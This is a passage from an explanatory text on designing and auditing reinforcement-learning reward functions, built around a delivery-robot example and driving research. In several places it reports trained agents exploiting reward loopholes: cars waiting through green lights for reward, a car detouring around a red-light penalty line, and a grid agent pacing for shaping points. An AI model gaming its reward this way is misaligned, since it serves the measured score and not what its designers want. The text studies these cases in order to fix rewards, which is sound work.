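With straight-line value functions and an additive utility, these rewards are the same fixed coefficients as before, such as a penalty of 0.08 for each near miss. With curved value functions, the penalty depends on how many near misses have already happened, so the reward has to use a running count, and the robot has to observe that count to learn from the reward. For example, if managers think going from five near misses to three is worth half as much as going from five to none, the penalty is 0.067 each for the first three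 near misses and 0.10 each for the fourth and fifth. With the multiplicative form, the penalty for a near miss also depends on how long the trip takes.

Discounting can undo the managers' weights even when the step rewards are right. Many training methods multiply each reward by a discount factor for every step before it arrives. At 0.99 per step, a penalty 200 steps away counts for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its full value. If the robot takes a step every six seconds, 200 steps is a 20-minute trip.

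The managers' coefficients make one near miss as bad as two minutes of pedestrian delay. With this discount, a near miss at the customer's door is only as bad as 16 seconds of delay outside the depot. The discount shrinks the penalty for slowness even more, because the extra minutes of a slow trip always come at the end. Going from 20 minutes to 40 should add a penalty of 0.24, but the discounted penalty is 0.014, about 6% of that. A near miss in the first few seconds still carries nearly the full penalty of 0.08. The robot would be slow, and inspecting the coefficients would not reveal the problem.

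For trips that are sure to end, the simplest remedy is to use no discount. If the training method needs one, a penalty 200 steps away keeps 98% of its value with a discount factor of 0.9999.

In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) argue that the discount expresses a preference, though reward designers usually treat it as a technical setting. In their example, an agent can collect small gold nuggets nearby or large ones far away, and its choice depends on both the discount and the nuggets' rewards. If people do want good things sooner, the order of calculation also matters. Abbas advises discounting the value first and then applying the utility function to the total. A reward that applies a curved utility function at each step and then discounts the results reverses this order, and generally represents a different attitude to risk.

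### Preferences that no step reward expresses

A *Markov reward* depends only on the agent's current state, its action and perhaps the next state. Most reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some preferences over policies, and some over trajectories, match no Markov reward.

One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The delivery robot has a similar problem if the managers want it to pass people consistently on one side and do not mind which. Suppose a reward makes "left in both streets" and "right in both streets" equally good and better than anything else. Then left and right must have equal rewards within each street. "Left, then right", which the managers wanted to rule out, is therefore just as good.

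Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that take a task and a small, fully described environment and either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. They tested one of these on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, in environments with a handful of states. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and this happened more often as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are probably stranger than what a company would ask for, so we can infer little about practice from the exact failure rates. A more important result for designers is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

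Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. Four of their five conditions are the standard ones for a utility function to exist. The fifth concerns time, and without discounting it can be tested with another coin toss. Heads gives a trip with four near misses, and tails gives a trip with none. The managers must choose which of these trips will start with one additional near miss. The condition requires them to be indifferent, so managers who think a fifth near miss is worse than a first violate it. This is the same test as additive independence, with the earlier and later parts of a trip in place of the attributes.

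With discounting, the fifth condition requires an earlier event to shrink all differences between possible futures by a fixed factor, the discount for that event. The discount can vary between events, but the person's preferences determine it, so an engineer cannot choose it for convenience.

Often a designer can fix this by adding the relevant history to the state. If the robot's state includes the side on which it last passed someone, or the number of near misses so far, the latest step contains what the reward needs, though the robot then has a larger problem to learn. A designer can also keep several step rewards separate. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), some combination of them can pick out any set of deterministic policies, those that never choose at random. Bowling and colleagues reply that anyone who uses this extra freedom has preferences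 that break at least one of the five conditions.

### What linear weights can miss

Suppose training can produce three policies, which the managers score from 0 to 1 on safety and on speed. The first scores (1, 0), the second (0, 1) and the third (0.4, 0.4). With a weight of w on safety and 1 − w on speed, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third policy never has the highest sum, whatever the weights.

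Yet neither of the other two policies is better than the third on both objectives. The third belongs to the *Pareto front*, the set of policies for which no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that are best for some choice of weights form a smaller set, the *convex hull*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that weighted sums are still by far the most popular way of reducing several objectives to one.

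Missing the third policy is a problem only if somebody wants it. For managers whose utility is a weighted sum of these scores, it is never the best of the three. It ranks second when the weights are uneven, and is worst or tied for worst when they are fairly even. But people who value balance, and so judge a policy by its lower score, would prefer the third policy, which gets 0.4 while the other two get 0.

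However, the robot can beat the third policy on both objectives, on average, by tossing a coin before each trip. If it follows the first policy on heads and the second on tails, its average is (0.5, 0.5). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) reports that, in general, if people accept randomizing and care about averages, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums can find are enough to cover the whole Pareto front.

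This explains an apparent conflict between two papers. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, when random choice is allowed, every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some weights. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) argues that weighted sums recover only the corners. Both are right, because at equal weights the coin toss between the two policies scores 0.5, but so does each policy alone, so the reward does not steer training toward the mixture.

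The coin toss also fails when every run has to be balanced. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, imagine a delivery company with two large clients. Choosing at random between a policy that serves only one client and a policy that serves only the other is fair on average, but in any given run one client gets nothing and may end the contract. The robot's coin toss has the same problem, which the third policy avoids if it scores (0.4, 0.4) on every trip.

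| Policy | Average result | Lower score of the average result | Average of each trip's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The third column shows the *scalarized expected return*, the utility of the average result. The last column shows the *expected scalarized return*, the average utility of single runs. The two are equal when utility is a weighted sum and can differ otherwise. A designer can also apply a utility function at every step and add up the results, which gives a third value.

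*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a program's decisions can depend on what utility is applied to. The program assigned three workers of differing skill to three tasks with toxic exposure, every day for a month. When it maximized the average utility of single months, it rotated the workers and kept each one's monthly dose near the limit. When it maximized the utility of the average month, it protected the two more experienced workers at the third's expense. When utility was applied to each day, it mostly left people on the tasks that matched their skills. The researchers used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and ran each only three times, so part of the difference may come from the algorithms.

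Decision analysts elicit utility from gambles over single outcomes, so their theory supports using the average utility of single runs. But the people being interviewed decide what counts as one outcome. A pedestrian experiences one trip, while the company pays for electricity by the month. If the managers care about the fleet's monthly total, the analyst should ask them about gambles over monthly totals.

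### Choosing weights after training

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that the usual trial and error with weights is a half-blind search that stops at the first acceptable policy, even if another would be much better. It also leaves engineers to guess at trade-offs that someone else should decide, such as how much flood risk a government should accept for more hydropower. The weights also have no simple relation to the results, so doubling the reward for power output will not generally double the output.

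*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* keeps a separate reward for each objective and trains a set of policies, so people can choose after seeing what is attainable. The robot's managers might learn that cutting near misses from two per trip to one takes three extra minutes and that eliminating the last one takes fifteen, which they could not learn from an interview before training.

Training a separate agent for every set of weights would be slow, so many methods train one neural network that takes the weights as an input along with the agent's observations. The weights change at random during training, and the network learns to behave suitably for each set. The user can then see how different weights affect the behaviour, or update the weights when priorities change, without retraining.

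Separate scores also make decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has broken a vase. An agent with a single reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute the 0.5% estimate or the priority given to the dog over the vase.

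They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a transmission part that should engage both quickly and smoothly, as evidence that the wider search can produce better policies. The first study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of its policies were better than the first study's.

People still need a way to find their preferred policy in a large set. *Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a display that arranges behaviours on a map, with similar ones close together. In the demonstration, a simulated walker has to do the splits under a reward with four weighted terms. A user sees that the walker in the largest cluster just keeps its body straight and falls over, and moves to another cluster where it attempts the task. After 15 queries, the system reached average utilities of 0.95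 and 0.97 under two models of a user, 2.6% and 7.5% better than the standard method of comparing two behaviours at a time. These users were simulated, so the experiment does not show whether real people would choose as well.

Elicitation is still useful when the user chooses afterwards. With many objectives, the Pareto front can be too large to compute, let alone look through, and Hayes and colleagues recommend starting with whatever the user can already say about utility. Limits from an interview, such as a near miss being worth between 5.3 and 8.9 minutes, would greatly narrow the search. Exact weights, however, can be hard to name. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an investor may not know whether profit deserves a weight of 0.7 or 0.8, and that a small error can produce a very different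 policy. A set of trained policies would show the investor whether the difference matters.

If the designer trains the set of policies only with weighted sums, it will not include the balanced third policy. The policies will also fail to take account of blocked wheelchair users if none of the separate rewards measures whether wheelchair users are blocked.

### Targets instead of weights

People often find it easier to say what is good enough than to set weights. A manager may not know how much weight to give a near miss but still be sure that a trip should take under 30 minutes with at most one. Herbert Simon called aiming for good enough *satisficing*. Vamplew and colleagues mention a safety argument for it: an agent that keeps maximizing a slightly wrong reward may do harm to gain a little more of it, while an agent with a target has no reason to go past it. Their simplest version gives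 the agent a utility that falls as its total moves away from the target in either direction.

In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke (2026) replace weights with pass-fail tests on whole trajectories. Their program compares two trajectories at a time and ranks the one that passes more tests higher. If both pass every test, they count as equal. For other ties, the program first checks the test that past trajectories have failed most often, then compares measures of progress, such as speed. It learns a return from these comparisons, splits the return into step rewards and trains the agent on them.

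They tried this on a simulated two-legged walker that should run fast with its torso upright and high enough off the ground. The benchmark's own reward gives height three times the weight of uprightness and multiplies the result by a term for speed. An agent trained on that reward ran upright but too low. The agent trained on tests was just as fast and met both posture targets, though its behaviour was less steady. With a different learning algorithm, training on tests did about as well as training on the benchmark rewards on some tasks and much worse on others. The result shows that targets can beat one hand-made reward, but nobody had elicited that reward's weights, and its formula is not a weighted sum. We still don't know how targets would compare with carefully elicited weights.

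Targets also imply trade-offs that nobody stated. The program counts passes, which gives each test equal weight, so it ranks a trip that passes on time and energy but has four near misses above a trip that passes only on safety. A strict priority ordering, in which safety always comes first, would avoid this but has other problems.

Limits on averages can also reverse a choice between two policies. Suppose the managers allow at most one near miss per trip on average. A careful policy has one near miss and takes 35 minutes, and a hasty one has two and takes 25, so they choose the careful one. Then the company decides to use a third, very slow policy with no near misses on half of its trips. Combined with the careful policy it averages half a near miss, and combined with the hasty one it averages exactly one. Both combinations are allowed and the hasty one is faster, so the managers switch.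 Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that such limits break a standard condition for having a utility function, which is that mixing the same alternative into both options should never change the choice. The reversal makes sense if the limit is a legal quota for the whole fleet. If the managers only picked a round number, they should ask what one more near miss is worth.

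## Testing a reward function with questions about whole outcomes

The managers' reward now subtracts 0.08 for each near miss, 0.012 for each minute on the road, 0.08 for each dollar of energy and 0.04 for each minute of pedestrian delay. The best possible trip takes 20 minutes and uses $1 of energy, so its return is −0.32. A robot that never leaves the depot gets 0, which is higher than the return for any delivery, even though every weight came from a careful interview.

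The cause is that the reward leaves out the constant of 1.32 in the managers' score. This doesn't change how trips rank against each other, but it does change how they compare with staying in the depot, which nobody asked the managers about. The analyst can ask them to describe a trip so bad that they wouldn't care whether it was made or cancelled. Suppose they describe a trip with three near misses that takes 30 minutes, uses $2 of energy and causes no pedestrian delay. That trip has a return of −0.76, so adding 0.76 for each completed delivery makes it tie with staying in the depot.

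Anyone can audit a finished reward function by picking a few outcomes that people find easy to rank, calculating the return of each, and checking whether the returns give the same ranking. This takes only arithmetic, and it works whether the weights came from an interview or from guesswork.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them published between 2017 and 2020. For ten of the papers, they pieced together the complete reward function, usually by writing to the researchers.

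| Check | What counts as a failure | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for habits as well as outcomes, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly rewarded habits |
| Preference order | People agree that one outcome is better, but the other has the higher return | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The return favours gambles that people would refuse | All 9 failed |
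| Learnable loopholes | A trained agent keeps doing something unwanted because it pays | 1 known case |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward | All 10 failed |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
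| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount, the time step or the rules for ending a run | 9 of 10 |

The first five checks identify flaws, while the last three only give warnings. The result for missing attributes is the most subjective, because Knox and colleagues judged it against their own list of what matters in driving.

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. But the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave one point per metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 for a collision that did the maximum damage, which equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a 1 km route, the car that crashes gets a return of 501 and the parked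 car gets 0. Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds, and they ignored discounting, but the gap is too large to depend on these details.

### How much risk a reward allows

A reward can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still favour reckless driving. Suppose a car gets 10 points for reaching its destination, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash halfway. The auditor looks for the probability of success, p, at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

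10p − 100(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 100/110, or 0.909, so ten trips succeed for every one that crashes. On a 10 km route, the ten successful trips cover 100 km and the other covers 5 km before the crash. Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 105 km. In general,

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

If the stakeholders would accept only one collision per million kilometres, the car needs 99,999.5 successes for each crash. The crash penalty must then be 10 times that number, or 999,995, instead of 100. The right penalty also depends on route length, because each success earns 10 points regardless of distance. On 1 km routes, the original reward would allow a collision every 10.5 km.

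Only two of the nine driving rewards ranked the crash below staying parked, so only these two had a break-even point. Those points were one collision every 1.02 km and one every 110 metres. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car crashing every 1.02 km would crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that teenager's, although one was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

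The agent may not learn from the penalty the designer wrote. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox warns about training programs that clip rewards, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. With −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, the break-even point on a 10 km route is one collision per 10 million km. If the program clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the break-even point becomes one collision per 15 km.

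The crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked does not predict how often the trained car will crash. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a driving agent among copies of itself, with a reward modelled on that of an earlier system, Gigaflow. The agent gained 0.25 points for each waypoint it reached and, at the highest setting, lost 2 points for a collision at 10 metres per second. Counting only these two terms, a drive with eight waypoints scores better on average than staying parked as long as fewer than two drives in three end in a crash halfway. Yet the better of their two models hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did on the same test routes, and Gigaflow's developers reported over 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

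An agent that can avoid crashes without giving up much else will do so even if the penalty for crashing is small. The size of the penalty matters when the agent must give up more to avoid crashes, for example by slowing down at every blind corner or refusing to drive in fog.

### Rewards for good habits

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards that guide an agent towards good behaviour, usually because the real goal is too distant to learn from. The 13 papers that clearly did this rewarded habits such as steering straight and keeping away from other vehicles. In the racing game, the researchers acknowledged that their car did not take the best racing line because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

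In Knox's example of how shaping goes wrong, an agent on a grid gets 1 point for each step towards a goal and 0 for any other step. It can earn more by walking back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

*Potential-based shaping* avoids this by making the agent pay back what it earned whenever it retreats. The designer gives every state a number, Φ, called its potential, and adds this to the reward at each step:

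γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. For the delivery robot, with no discount, the potential could rise by 1 for every 100 metres it gets closer to the customer. Going forward 100 metres and back again then earns nothing. Over a whole run, all the terms cancel except the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every run starts in the same place, and the designer sets the final potential to zero however the run ends, shaping adds the same amount to every run and cannot change their ranking. Without the rule about the final potential, a robot that crashed halfway would keep the points for half the journey.

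In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a loophole in Roach, a popular shaped reward for driving. It rewarded the car for standing still at red lights, so some cars learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Jaeger and colleagues replaced most of the shaping with a single reward for the percentage of the route completed, reduced for faults such as speeding. They then trained cars on each reward and compared their driving scores, which combine progress with a penalty for infractions. With training batches of 256 samples, cars trained on the Roach reward scored 34 and those trained on the simple reward scored 21. With batches of 1,024, the Roach score fell to 2 and the simple reward's score rose to 38.

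### The case for small penalties

Jaeger and colleagues' reward still fails the test about crashes, because it scores a car that crashes partway above one that stays parked. A car that completes half the route and then crashes gets 50 points minus a penalty of 1, and a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that a policy that crashes constantly early in training would not lose points by starting to drive.

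The main argument against requiring realistic penalties is that if a crash loses a million points, an untrained agent correctly learns not to drive and never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or use shaping openly. The penalty that works for training depends on the agent's current skill, even though people want the same things from the finished car throughout. They suggest setting the true penalty first, training with a much smaller one, and raising the training penalty to the true value as the agent improves. This was only a proposal, and they left it to later work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass the checks.

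Other recent rewards also have modest collision penalties. The break-even rates below assume a 10 km route and count only the points for arriving and for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, which breaks even at one such collision per 11 km. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 and subtracts 50, which breaks even at one collision per 10 km. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) gives 200 and subtracts 500, which breaks even at one per 30 km. All three rewards also have step-by-step terms that would change these rates.

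Performance measures need the same test. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark that gives a drive zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. A car that stays parked therefore scores the same as one that causes a crash, and a program that crashes on 99 drives and completes one gets a higher average than a program that never moves the car.

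Questions about gambles can also test parts of a reward unrelated to crashes. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average half the route, so a reward for the share of the route completed, like the one in *CaRL*, scores them equally. Knox and colleagues prefer the taxi that cancels.

### Tuning by trial and error

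All eight driving teams that described their process adjusted the weights or attributes until the trained agent behaved well. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*).

They studied the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its task is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. A reward assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

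Booth and colleagues first trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new rankings barely correlated with the old ones (0.04 to 0.12). One reward produced about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. Designers who tune a reward until training succeeds may therefore be fitting it to their training settings.

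The researchers then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. A reward of 1 point for each step without hunger would have expressed the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid.

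The most common mistake, made by 83% of participants, was to judge each state separately. One participant gave the agent 1 point when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and −1 when it was both. The best policy under that reward is to stand by the water and drink forever. Asking participants to compare whole runs would have exposed the problem, since nobody who wants the agent fed would rank a run with no meals above one with several.

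Among the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 68% had overfitted. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if an earlier attempt by the same person did much better with any one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, and the study used a single toy task, so the percentage may not carry over to larger projects.

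Knox and colleagues advise defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the agent learn. For the delivery robot, the coefficients from the interview would stay fixed while engineers tuned a separate shaping term. They accept one other kind of tuning. If watching the trained robot teaches the managers something about what they want, the managers should change the reward to match.

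### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn these comparisons into a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or gambles between them, and a program ranks the same set by expected return. The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With no ties, it is

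(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

In their example, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above the parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

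If the crash penalty is 100 instead of 50, the gamble is worth −1 and the coefficient rises to 1. But this reward allows a collision every 105 km on a 10 km route. A perfect score means only that the reward orders the outcomes the person ranked in the same way, and a 10% chance of a crash is too easy a test for a car. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, so a disagreement about a fatal risk lowers it only as much as a disagreement about a slightly late arrival.

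Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping when all the trajectories start in the same way. In the hungry and thirsty grid world, scores based on 12 varied trajectories closely matched scores based on 1,200, so a person may not have to rank many trajectories.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between two rewards for that grid world. Eleven practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and tried to pick the reward that matched it. The better choice was the one that produced better-performing agents.

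| Information about each reward | Better reward chosen | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward only | 65% | 3.19 |
| The reward and its coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| The reward, its coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Three participants chose perfectly without the coefficient, but most did much better with it. The "expert" was the same formula that measured the agents' performance, so its ranking had none of the errors real experts make. The study shows that the coefficient makes a good ranking easier to use. It did not test how to get such a ranking, and the participants chose between existing rewards instead of writing their own.

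### What an audit can miss

An auditor can find a missing attribute by comparing two outcomes that differ only in that attribute. If the delivery robot's return is the same whether or not it waits on a dropped kerb, the reward ignores the kerb. But this method only finds attributes that someone thinks to test. A failed comparison also doesn't show which coefficient to change, and fitting new weights to people's answers is a separate task.

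Faults in a measure are harder to find by asking people to compare written outcomes. Sisask and colleagues' reward penalized crossing a red light, so comparing running the light with waiting for it would not have revealed a problem. But in their simulator, the line that triggered the penalty covered only the lane entering the junction. The trained car sometimes drove around the line in the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected.

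Knox and colleagues describe a test for such cases. The auditor takes a recorded run with the unwanted behaviour, changes as little as possible to remove it, and calculates the return for both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. In the red-light example, the auditor would use the simulator's penalty code to compare the drive through the oncoming lane with the same drive edited so that the car waits at the line. This test needs a trained agent, because the designers had not thought of the detour until the car took it.

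## Building a reward from objectives and comparisons

An audit can show that a reward ranks two trips in the wrong order, but the designer still has to find weights that rank them correctly. One approach treats each answer to "which trip is better?" as evidence about the weights. People can answer without giving a number, and a program can choose the comparisons so that it needs only a few.

### How an answer rules out weights

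Suppose pedestrian delay is the same on every trip, so only near misses, trip time and energy cost matter. The managers' weights for these, rescaled to sum to 1, are again 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. An analyst who doesn't know them starts with every possible set of three weights, which together form a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one attribute, and the point in the middle gives each attribute a third.

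The analyst asks whether the managers would rather remove five near misses or save 20 minutes. They choose to remove the near misses, so safety must have a larger weight than speed. The weights that would make the two improvements equally valuable lie on a straight line from the energy corner of the triangle to the midpoint of the opposite side. The managers' answer rules out the half of the triangle on the speed side of that line, and their answers to further questions rule out more.

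| Choice | Answer | Weights ruled out | Triangle left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove five near misses or save 20 minutes | Near misses | Speed above safety | 1/2 |
| Save 20 minutes or save $2 | 20 minutes | Energy above speed | 1/6 |
| Avoid one near miss or save eight minutes | Eight minutes | A near miss worth more than eight minutes | 1/12 |
| Avoid one near miss or save $1.50 | $1.50 | A near miss worth more than $1.50 | About 1/24 |

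After two answers, the analyst knows only the order of the weights, and the centre of the region of weights consistent with those answers gives the rank-order centroid weights. After four answers, the analyst knows that a near miss is worth between four and eight minutes, and between 40 cents and $1.50. The managers' own rates of 6.7 minutes and $1 fall within these ranges.

The cuts are straight because the score is a weighted sum. If two trips differ in value by Δ₁ on safety, Δ₂ on speed and Δ₃ on energy, the managers prefer the first trip when

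w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ > 0

In the third question, one near miss is a fifth of the safety range and eight minutes is two fifths of the time range, so choosing the eight minutes means 0.4w(speed) is greater than 0.2w(safety). With four attributes, the triangle becomes a pyramid, and each answer cuts it along a plane.

The managers might give either answer to a comparison, so no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining possible weights. Ten well-chosen comparisons, each removing about half, narrow the weights to about a thousandth of the triangle. Two swing ratings would fix all three weights at once, but with the rounding and range errors that come with asking people for numbers.

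### Choosing the next question

In robotics this approach goes back to Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They noted that people find it hard to demonstrate some behaviours, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, or to say how much reward a behaviour should get. Their program showed people two trajectories and asked which they preferred. It generated new trajectories that obeyed the physics of the car, and chose the pair for which the person's answer was expected to rule out the largest volume of possible weights. In simulated driving it found the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate their own trajectories. Market researchers had used the same geometric approach to learn shoppers' preferences some years earlier.

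Questions that split the remaining weights evenly can be very hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows only that its user wants it to move at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve this range, but nobody can tell those speeds apart.

They also proved that the volume formula gives its highest score to a useless question, one that shows two identical trajectories. The formula allows for mistakes by assuming that people choose the better option with a probability that rises with its advantage. When the options are identical, each has a 50% chance of being chosen under every set of weights. Either answer then halves the probability of every set of weights, and the formula counts this as removing half the volume, even though the answer gives no information about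 the weights. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually got stuck before finding this one.

Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest *information gain*:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty of a person who knows the weights

For two identical trips, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero. If half the possible weights strongly favour one trip and half strongly favour the other, the first term is still one bit but the second is almost zero, so the gain is almost one bit. The program can't predict the answer to such a question, but the managers will find it easy to answer. The same calculation determines when to stop, which is when even the best question would provide too little information to justify the person's time.

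Fifteen people tried both kinds of question in simulations of driving and of tossing objects into baskets, and 12 tried them with a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions of each kind in a random order without knowing which was which. They found the information-gain questions easier, and in both simulations they preferred the behaviour those questions produced. Participants had first ranked the attributes to encourage consistent answers, so people without that preparation might do worse.

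*APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for these methods, covers later variants in which a person picks the best of several trajectories, or in which the goal is to find the best trajectory without determining the weights. A designer who needs a reward for future training still has to determine the weights, because the best trajectory may change when the streets change.

### From wishes to a list of measures

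Sadigh and colleagues began with a list of attributes that someone had already chosen. In August 2026, Shi and Knox proposed a process that starts earlier, with a description of the task in ordinary language. The why-questions of value-focused thinking turn that description into fundamental objectives, and the designer finds one or more measures for each.

Some of their example measures are weak. They suggest recording collisions through peak acceleration or jerk, but a car that rolls slowly into a pedestrian would barely register. When an agent could exploit a measure, they recommend using several at once, so that to exploit them all the agent would have to behave much as people want.

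The next step can undo that precaution, because it removes measures that seem redundant. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each measure to the measures it affects. A measure counts as covered if it is in the reward or all its direct causes are covered. Given a cost for each measure, a standard network-flow algorithm finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything. For the delivery robot, near misses cause complaints, so a reward that includes near misses also covers complaints. The algorithm then leaves complaints out, which avoids punishing the same event twice.

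Shi and Knox assume that the designer can work out what causes what, but a missing arrow can remove an objective. For example, people also complain about blocked pavements. If the designer doesn't draw an arrow from blocked pavements to complaints, the algorithm drops complaints from the list of objectives, even though they may have been the only sign of pedestrian delay.

Costs can also push the algorithm towards means objectives. Suppose the graph shows two causes of near misses, the robot's speed around people and the distance it keeps from them. Counting near misses requires someone to watch video, while the robot can log speed and distance for almost nothing, so the cheapest cover is speed and distance. The resulting reward favors driving slowly and keeping away, whether or not the robot frightens anyone. Knox and colleagues criticized similar rewards for good habits in driving research.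 The substitution would be harmless if speed and distance completely determined near misses in a way that a weighted sum could capture, but a hand-drawn graph is unlikely to meet that condition.

### Cutting planes

Shi and Knox then fit the weights with comparisons. Their program finds a central point in the region of weights consistent with earlier answers, then constructs two hypothetical trips whose comparison divides the region through that point. The point can be the *analytic centre*, which has the largest product of distances to the region's boundaries. The trips don't have to come from a simulator or a recording, so the program can make any cut and round the trips' numbers to make them easier to read.

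The number of questions is of order n log κ, where n is the number of attributes and

κ = nR/ε

Here R is the starting size of the region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. For the robot's three attributes, a starting size of 1 and an error of 0.01, κ is 300 and n log κ is about 17. Making the error ten times smaller raises n log κ only to 24, while using 11 attributes with the original error raises it to 77. These are not exact counts, because "of order" leaves out a constant multiplier, but they show that the count grows slowly with precision and faster with the number of attributes.

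Shi and Knox report no experiments with people or in simulation. The bound comes from optimization theory and assumes that every question is answered correctly.

### Answers that cannot conflict

Shi and Knox present consistency as a benefit of their method. Every cut goes through the interior of the remaining region, so some weights remain whichever answer the managers give. The final weights therefore agree with every answer, and the managers never see the same question twice.

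But this would be true even if the managers answered at random. Suppose they misread the first question and choose to save 20 minutes. The program then rules out any rate of four minutes or more per near miss, including their real rate of 6.7. Their later answers are all honest, and those that compare near misses with minutes push the estimate up towards four, where it stops. The interview ends with precise weights and no contradictions, but the weight on near misses is too low, so the robot is too willing to frighten people.

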